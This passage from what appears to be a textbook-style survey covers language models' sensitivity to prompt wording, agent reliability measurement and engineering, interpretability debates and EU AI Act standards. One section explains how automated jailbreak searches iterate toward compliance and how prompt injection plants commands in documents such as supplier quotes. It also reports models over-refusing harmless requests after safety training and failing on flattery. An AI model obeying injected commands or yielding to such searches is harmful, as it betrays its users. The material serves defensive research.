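Early studies found large effects. Sclar and colleagues tested several models from 2023 on 53 tasks, using ten random prompt layouts for each task. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for Llama 2 13B, was 76. Cao and colleagues scored models by how often a judge preferred their answers to GPT-4 Turbo's. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with the worst of eleven wordings for each request, 29.2% on average, and 54.9% with the best.

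*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, this moved the scores of three small open models by 18 to 29 points. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". Its average over 30 characters was 69.3%, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. GPT-4o was fairly steady with most separators but failed badly with one, and the average alone does not show that failure.

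Some of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring method. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested Gemma-2 on science questions with 12 prompt templates. When they scored the model by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates. When another language model judged its written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Sclar and colleagues' main results also relied on option probabilities, so the gaps they reported may partly reflect the scoring method.

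Hua and colleagues conclude that models are less sensitive to wording than people had believed. The conclusion is convincing for average accuracy but less so for individual answers. When human graders checked the answers, only 73% of questions had the same verdict under all 12 templates. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. As in the worked example, average accuracy can stay steady even when many individual answers switch between right and wrong.

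### Newer models

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models on 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Each prompt had nine variants. Three reworded it, three added a harmless extra requirement, and three slightly changed the requirement or the task. A model passed a group only if it passed the original prompt and all nine variants.

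| Model | Original prompt | Original and three rewordings | Original and all nine variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1% | 88.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 61.6% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 passed four prompts in a row 90.4% of the time. If its failures were independent, that rate would be 0.959⁴ = 85%, so its failures cluster on certain requests. Dong and colleagues normally had models choose the most probable token at each step, which removes sampling noise. Users who get sampled answers may see somewhat more variation.

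Larger and newer models generally did better on this test, and more reasoning usually helped, especially for GPT-5-mini. But Llama-3.3-70B was the best open model even though it doesn't reason before answering, and more reasoning made Qwen3-32B worse. Cao and colleagues and Su and colleagues, by contrast, had found that size raised average scores without making models steadier. The studies used different models and measured different things. A more accurate model will pass more groups even if wording affects it just as much, while the gap between a weak model's best and worst scores can look small because all its scores are low.

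Even recent models can be sensitive to an odd phrasing. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked for answers of exactly N words, where N was 5, 8, 10 or 12. These are the pooled results for 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5:

| Instruction | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.2% |
| "Your answer should have no length other than N words" | 36.9% |
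| "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" | 34.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 27.9% |
| "Use no word count except N" | 18.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plainest instruction and fifth with the last one, for which Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first. Five people all read "no length other than N words" as a demand for exactly N, but the models still scored 12 points lower with that wording, so misunderstanding probably isn't the whole explanation, at least by human standards. Negative phrasing isn't the whole explanation either, because moving the number to the end of a positive sentence reduced success from 54.9% to 36.7% in a comparison of nine models. The "avoid" wording also did best when the task was to produce data in a strict format.

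These gaps are probably larger than those most users would notice, since few people write "use no word count except 8". GPT-5.5 also ran with reasoning turned off and replies limited to 120 tokens, which left little room to draft an answer and count its words. The results are therefore weak evidence about models that reason before answering.

There is little evidence on the newest models. *AlienBench* (2026) scored the novelty of imagined alien life under six wordings of one prompt. Claude Opus 5.5's average ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. Opus scored higher than GPT-6 Astra with the original wording but lower with two of the five others. With only ten answers per wording, some of this variation may be due to chance.

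Other tests found that rewording had little effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) detected no statistically reliable shift in four models' decisions across 262 reworded prompts. *PersistBench* (2026) tested whether models misuse stored information about a user, for example by bringing it up where it doesn't belong. On 50 cases, paraphrasing changed the rate of this failure from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. On cases that tested flattery, Gemini 3 Pro failed every time with both the original and the paraphrased wording.

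### Searching for text that defeats a refusal

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. An attacker can automate the search for one with a program that varies the prompt, scores how far each reply has moved from refusal towards compliance, keeps the variations that raise the score, and repeats. With access to the weights, the program can use gradients to suggest which tokens to replace, much as image attacks use them to choose pixel changes, but it then has to test each replacement. Without the weights, a second language model can propose new prompts and revise them based on the replies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method of this kind that aims to succeed in as few queries as possible.

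A jailbreaker's search for a prompt resembles projected gradient descent without the projection, because the jailbreaker can rewrite the whole prompt as long as the reply is still useful. A guarantee for small edits alone would therefore not cover most jailbreaks.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, treat jailbreaks as failures of invariance. The harmful request is the same whether or not a fictional scenario surrounds it, so the refusal should be the same too. Their method starts with two copies of a model. One copy, the student, sees the disguised request x̃ and writes a reply y. The other, which stays fixed, sees the plain request x and scores the same reply. For each token yₜ, training reduces

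δₜ = log P_student(yₜ | x̃, earlier tokens) − log P_fixed(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

Suppose the student gives a compliant word a probability of 0.6 and the fixed copy gives it 0.06. Then δₜ is log 10, or about 2.3, and training makes that word less likely. No one has to write example refusals, but the method works only if the original model already refuses the plain request.

This training cut the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks on the three models from between 32% and 38% to at most 1%. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model, rewarding it for drawing out harmful replies, and about 99% of its attacks still failed. This is a much better test than a fixed list of attacks, but the attacker was a small model trained for a limited number of rounds, so a stronger one might do better.

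Training for invariance can also make a model refuse too many harmless requests. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used an earlier version of the idea on Gemini 2.5 Flash, training it to repeat its own replies to the plain requests. On one test, attack success fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. However, the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful, answering only 75.5% of them. A second method, which matched activations instead of replies, answered 88.3% of these requests but let through 38.1% of attacks on average over two tests, compared with 5.7% for the first method.

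### Commands inside documents

The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas in prompt injection it is an outsider who has put instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to compare quotes from three suppliers, and one quote contains a paragraph telling AI systems to recommend that supplier. The paragraph may be long and grammatical, and it is a large change that a person reading the quote would notice at once.

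General stability is the wrong aim here, because the assistant's answer should depend heavily on the documents. If a supplier halves its price, the recommendation may well need to change. The aim is selective invariance, which means responding to a document's facts while ignoring its commands. Let y(u, f, c) be the answer to a user's request u when the documents contain facts f and commands c. A secure and useful assistant satisfies two conditions:

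y(u, f, c) = y(u, f, c′) for any commands c and c′

y(u, f, c) ≠ y(u, f′, c) whenever f and f′ call for different answers

When answers are sampled, the test compares probabilities rather than single replies. It needs both conditions, because an assistant that never opened the documents would satisfy the equality every time and still be useless, like the image classifier that always predicts "cat".

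Separating facts from commands is difficult because the same sentence can be either. If the user asks what an email wants them to do, the assistant should report the email's request without carrying it out. If the user asks the assistant to follow the steps in a manual, it should treat the manual's instructions as commands. What the model should obey therefore depends on who wrote the text and what the user asked for, so checking for a list of suspicious phrases isn't enough. Irpan and colleagues warn that models trained to ignore irrelevant text might learn to ignore too much, which would be a serious fault in an assistant that reads documents.

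Selective invariance is also limited as a defence because it doesn't protect against false information. A supplier whose instructions the assistant ignores can still lie about the price, and an assistant that uses the information in its documents will use the false price too.

### Whether steadier models are harder to attack

Paraphrase tests can show that a model is insecure, but not that it is secure. If an ordinary rewording of a harmful request gets a harmful answer, an attacker can succeed without a search. Passing the test shows only that the sampled wordings were safe. An attacker looks for wordings that are not, and can also change the meaning of the surrounding text, which a paraphrase by definition preserves.

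*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) found that giving a model a persona changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, and that the effects were much the same when the researchers described each persona in different words. The model's security therefore depended more on what the description meant than on its wording. Wording did matter in *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which found only moderate agreement across paraphrases on whether models gave way to persuasive pressure, so a test with one phrasing could easily misjudge a model.

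Researchers usually study sensitivity to rephrasing and resistance to attack separately. *Robustness in Large Language Models* lists them as different dimensions, and *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) tests everyday variations in language but leaves out optimised attacks. A literature search found no study that measured both across a range of models and checked whether the models less sensitive to rephrasing were also harder to attack.

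Model size is a poor substitute for that comparison. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), larger models tended to resist attacks better, but with only seven models the trend was not statistically significant. Training studies also don't show that making a model steadier on ordinary questions would protect it from jailbreaks. Han and colleagues and Irpan and colleagues succeeded by training on jailbreaks directly. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) trained models on difficult paraphrases, but the improvement it found was in answers to reworded questions in ordinary use.

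A correlation between output stability and adversarial robustness would also be hard to interpret if someone found one. Newer models may be both more stable and more robust simply because their developers worked on both. A fair comparison would have to use models of similar ability and include harmless requests, to catch models that refuse everything.

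## Reliability engineering for learned models

Testing a model with reworded inputs and attacks shows how it behaves on those particular inputs. A hospital or a bank also needs to know how often its whole system will fail over months of use, and what happens when it does. Reliability engineers have studied these questions for decades in aircraft, power stations and factories. Many of their methods apply to learned models, but the simplest calculations assume that parts fail independently, and learned models often fail together.

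### Failure rates, fault trees and redundancy

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which might be hours of flight, miles of driving or requests answered. If a part fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it runs for a time t without failing is

R(t) = e^(−λt)

A pump that fails once every 10,000 hours on average has a failure rate λ of 0.0001 per hour, so its chance of running for 1,000 hours without failing is e^(−0.1), or about 90%.

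In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail, and for each failure its causes, its effects, how to detect it and how to prevent it. For the pneumonia network, one entry would be using the source hospital to predict disease. The cause is training data pooled from hospitals with different disease rates, and the effect is worse performance at other hospitals. Testing at an outside hospital would reveal the problem, and equalizing disease rates across hospitals in the training data would reduce it.

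A fault tree starts from a harmful event and works back to its causes. An OR gate means any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur. Suppose an infected patient goes home untreated only if the network and a radiologist both miss the pneumonia, which is an AND gate. If each independently misses 10% of cases, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. The second reader provides redundancy, a backup for when the first fails.

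A backup doesn't help in a common-cause failure, where one cause makes both parts fail. Suppose 20% of infections are faint, and two readers each miss half of the faint ones, independently of each other, and none of the rest. Each reader misses 10% of infections, and both readers miss 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%. That is five times the 1% they would both miss if their errors were independent across all infections.

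Pan and colleagues argue that these methods still work for AI if engineers redefine some terms. Exposure may be measured in tool calls instead of hours, and a repair may mean retraining. The analysis also has to cover the connections between parts, because the result can be wrong even when no single part appears to have failed. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

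They also estimated failure rates for self-driving cars that four companies tested on California roads from 2017 to 2019, using 479 occasions when a car left autonomous mode. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, a decline of 1.9 standard errors. But the monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would produce. After a correction for this, Waymo's decline was no longer distinguishable from zero. The declines at Cruise and Pony AI remained distinguishable from zero.

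AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions, are harder to fit into this framework. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance all the requests and web pages an agent will encounter, and the software around it keeps changing.

### Backups that make the same mistakes

Running extra copies of the pneumonia network does not protect against its errors, because every copy misreads the same X-rays, whereas pumps of the same design rarely wear out on the same day. Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes.

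In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. This comparison is a little unfair to voting, because weaker models had an equal vote and a buyer may not know in advance which model is best. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though with 15 models some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

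*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. Statistical models fitted to how often pairs of models failed together predicted only about 2% to 3%, so engineers who measure only the overlap between pairs could underestimate the risk of all models failing together. Wrong answer keys might account for some of the 17, since they would make every model appear to fail.

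*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. The models a company would most want to use may therefore be poor backups for each other.

### Long chains of steps

If a task takes N steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing them all is p^N. With p = 0.99, that is about 50% for 70 steps. Rearranging the formula gives the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to s:

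N = log s / log p

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing about 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks possible.

Independence can be a poor assumption here too. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the segments of a workflow when it did each one separately. If failures were independent, it would complete 20 segments in a row about 35% of the time (0.949²⁰), but it achieved 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which skipped some of the earlier checks in a chain. The model's successes also clustered, because a model that could handle the early part of a workflow could usually handle the rest. In an extreme case, an agent that failed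 every step on 1% of tasks and no steps on the others would get 99% of steps right and complete 99% of tasks, however long they were.

Errors can also make further errors more likely. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long tasks to 0.44 in the last third. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4's code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Neither comparison proves that earlier errors caused later ones, because late steps may be harder and edits may fail more often in difficult code.

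*The Horizon Gap* (2026) therefore treats p^N as a useful baseline, not an established law. Finding out how often an agent completes 70-step tasks requires testing it on 70-step tasks. In the simple model from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, success over long runs depends mainly on how often the agent notices an error and recovers, which single-step accuracy does not measure.

### Why a failure rate does not measure security

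A failure rate depends on which inputs people normally send, and an attacker can choose different ones. Suppose a chatbot answers ten million ordinary requests a day and gives a dangerous answer to one in a million, or about ten a day. Someone who finds a prompt that reliably causes the failure can repeat it at will, and if they publish the prompt, other people can do the same with every copy of the model.

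A repair can reduce the risk of failure in ordinary use much more than the risk from an attacker. Suppose 1,000 equally common prompts cause the failure, and a repair fixes 999 of them. The failure rate in ordinary use falls by 99.9%, but an attacker who finds the last prompt still succeeds every time. The repair may make that prompt harder to find, but testers have to search for it as an attacker would to measure how much harder. Useful measures include the model's accuracy under attack and the number of attempts a capable attacker needs.

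Pan and colleagues therefore recommend testing the system with paraphrases, timeouts and changed data formats to measure its sensitivity to ordinary variation. They also recommend adversarial tests, which deliberately try to defeat the system's controls.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser and colleagues' 2026 study attempts to measure agent reliability in detail, separately from accuracy. It does not cover attacks. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The older ones include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

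The team tested agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles airline customers' requests, such as changing a booking. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of data and tools, and introduced faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls.

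The twelve metrics, grouped under four headings, all run from 0 to 1. The ranges below come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its results.

| Heading | Metrics | Range of combined scores |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same kinds of action; same order of actions; similar use of resources | 0.69–0.84 |
| Robustness | Performance despite tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | 0.84–0.99 |
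| Predictability | Confidence that matches the success rate (calibration); higher confidence on successes than on failures (discrimination); a Brier score that combines both | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; how mild the violations are | 0.77–1.00 |

For outcome consistency, let p be the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The score is the average over tasks of

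(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five attempts, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. A task also scores 1 if the agent fails all five attempts, because its behaviour is just as repeatable. The least accurate agent, which succeeded only 16.7% of the time, therefore had a fairly high score of 0.80. An early version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so figures quoted from the preprint are out of date.

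The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent had a reliability score of 0.85. Over time, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

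The improvement looks small partly because most agents already scored above 0.9 for robustness, which leaves little room for the average to rise. But some of the rise may reflect accuracy. The combined predictability score is one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so an agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a score equal to its accuracy. The lack of progress on consistency is the more convincing finding. Between the least reliable agent and the most reliable one, consistency rose only from 0.72 to 0.82, while predictability rose from 0.43 to 0.84.

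The study used one software setup per benchmark and a language model to judge safety, and it does not cover models released since mid-2026. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also consider the objection that a sufficiently accurate agent would be reliable anyway. That is true of an agent that never fails. In *New Paper*, they estimate that high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern.

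### The debugging loop

A reliability programme needs a routine for dealing with each failure. Pan and colleagues recommend the one that engineers call FRACAS, short for failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. For a learned model, the work can follow these steps:

| Step | Explanation and stability tools that help |
|---|---|
| Detect | Tests on data from new sources; rewordings and small input changes; attacks; clusters of similar errors |
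| Reproduce | Repeated runs with the same input and settings |
| Reduce to a minimal case | Deleting or replacing parts of the input; attribution to suggest which parts to try |
| Locate | Ablation and patching inside the model; influence scores and searches of the training data |
| Repair | Edited training data; steering, with a random direction as a control |
| Add a regression test | New cases with and without the suspected cue; cases that earlier repairs broke |
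| Monitor | Checks for unusual inputs; probes; confidence scores; incident reports |

Reproducing a failure can take several attempts if the model samples its answers. If a failure occurs 20% of the time, ten runs have an 89% chance of showing it at least once. Even with sampling turned off, rounding errors and server load can change an answer.

To reduce a failing case, the engineer keeps removing parts of the input as long as the failure persists. A 50-page prompt may shrink to two sentences, which makes every later experiment faster and easier to interpret. When the engineer removes part of an image, something has to fill the gap, and the engineer has to try several kinds of replacement because a grey patch can itself cause an error.

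A regression test checks that an old failure has not returned. In ordinary software, one saved input is often enough. A retrained model might get that input right by chance and still have the fault, so the test needs many new cases of the same kind. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − q)^n. It takes 299 straight passes to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and about three million for the same confidence that it is below one in a million. The cases must also resemble those the model will receive in use.

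Monitoring continues after the repair because evidence about a system no longer applies once someone changes the model, the prompt or the tools. For agents, Pan and colleagues recommend sending every action with outside effects through a separate check that the agent can't disable. Well-calibrated confidence scores can help decide which cases a person should see. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) describes a training method that rewards correct answers and penalises misplaced confidence. The method cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a question-answering test from 0.37 to 0.03.

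Practitioners may not follow such a loop. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, asked 18 of them how they would decide whether an image model was ready for use. The practitioners' methods varied widely, they overlooked some kinds of fault, and most did not know the research on debugging models.

### Barlow as a worked example

Barlow, the tool that Singla and colleagues built with features from a robust network, shows how part of the loop works in practice. Fault trees, which engineers draw from their knowledge of how a machine works, inspired its design. Nobody has such knowledge of an image classifier, so Barlow learns a small decision tree from the classifier's errors.

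A standard ImageNet classifier got 30.85% of purse images wrong, and Barlow linked these errors to a feature that responds to buckles. Images where this feature was weak had an error rate of 41.79% and accounted for 64.09% of all the errors on purses. These figures imply that such images made up about 47% of the purse images and that the error rate on the rest was about 21%, so the classifier was about twice as likely to misclassify purses without a visible buckle.

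Barlow ranks groups of images by multiplying each group's error rate by the share of errors it contains. For the purses without buckles, this gives 0.4179 × 0.6409 = 0.27. A group ranks high only if it is unusually error-prone and contains a large share of the errors, which helps engineers avoid spending time on a few odd images.

The next step requires human judgement. A buckle is a real part of many purses, so it deserves some weight, but less than the model gives it. Singla and colleagues call this an overemphasised feature and suggest hiding buckles in some of the training images. A dog collar is a spurious cue for a Rhodesian ridgeback, so they suggest adding photos of ridgebacks without collars.

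Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft tried the method, each examining two groups of images. All 14 could describe the features behind at least one group, and ten could describe both. Collecting more data was the most popular remedy. But nobody carried out a repair, so the study doesn't show that these remedies would work.

Barlow's branches show only associations, unlike a gate in a fault tree, which represents a known cause. Editing buckles in and out of the same photos would test whether a missing buckle causes the errors. Because Singla and colleagues also analysed the classifier's training images, which gave them about 1,300 per class instead of 50, an engineer would need to confirm the pattern on new photos before starting a repair.

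### Interpretable models or better validation?

If explanations are this uncertain, they may not be reliable enough for decisions about health or liberty. Two influential articles agree on this problem but propose different solutions.

Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should use models simple enough for people to follow. An explanation added afterwards can't be completely faithful to the model, because it would then be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user may not know which ones.

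Rudin also disputes that simple models must be less accurate. A list of three rules, based mainly on age and previous offences, predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that some US courts use. Anyone can check such a list by hand and notice when a clerk has entered the wrong number of offences, a mistake that can produce a wrong prediction for that person even if the model is accurate on average.

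The argument is strongest for data in meaningful columns, such as age and income. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so an interpretable image model has to learn its own concepts. Rudin and colleagues developed a prototype classifier that compares parts of images rather than whole images. In a 2021 reply, *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that noise too faint to see, or ordinary image compression, could change which parts the network treated as similar. An explanation built into a model can therefore also mislead users.

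In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that doctors should not rely on explanations to judge an individual prediction. A heat map can show that a network used part of a lung image, but not whether it responded to an infection there or to something irrelevant. The doctor has to guess, and may assume that the network used what a doctor would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues instead recommended thorough validation, including tests at other hospitals and, where possible, clinical trials. Doctors already prescribe drugs such as paracetamol, whose mechanism is only partly understood, because trials show that they work.

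The chest X-ray study partly supports them, since the test in Indiana revealed the fault and a heat map alone could not have established it. But validation provides little evidence about hospitals it did not include. The later experiment with unequal disease rates explained the failure, which helps predict where else it might occur.

The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Ghassemi and colleagues accept explanations as a way for developers to find faults, and Rudin objects specifically to explanations added to black boxes. Where a simple model performs as well as a complex one, Rudin's advice is hard to fault. Where no simple model does, as in much of medical imaging, the evidence favours using validation to decide whether to use a model and explanations to investigate its failures.

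### Laws and standards

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these practices for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article gives backups as one way to achieve this. It also requires suitable measures against attacks, including poisoned training data, adversarial examples and theft of confidential information. It sets no numerical requirements, such as a minimum accuracy under attack or a minimum certified radius.

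These duties do not apply yet because an amendment passed in 2026 postponed them, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products under Annex I apply from 2 August 2028. The pneumonia network would probably fall into the second group, as a medical device. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the changes as "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly buy time.

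One reason for the delay is late technical standards. A system that meets a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially listed, counts as complying with the matching part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one such standard, on quality management, so providers have no official test for robustness.

In March 2025, the US agency NIST updated its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which is voluntary guidance. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes defences and their limits. It gives developers a common vocabulary for threat models but doesn't set a standard that models must pass.

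The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess it. Part 2, a standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range. Both are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them. Neither is yet a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following them could give a provider evidence of robustness but would not create a legal presumption that the system complies with Article 15.
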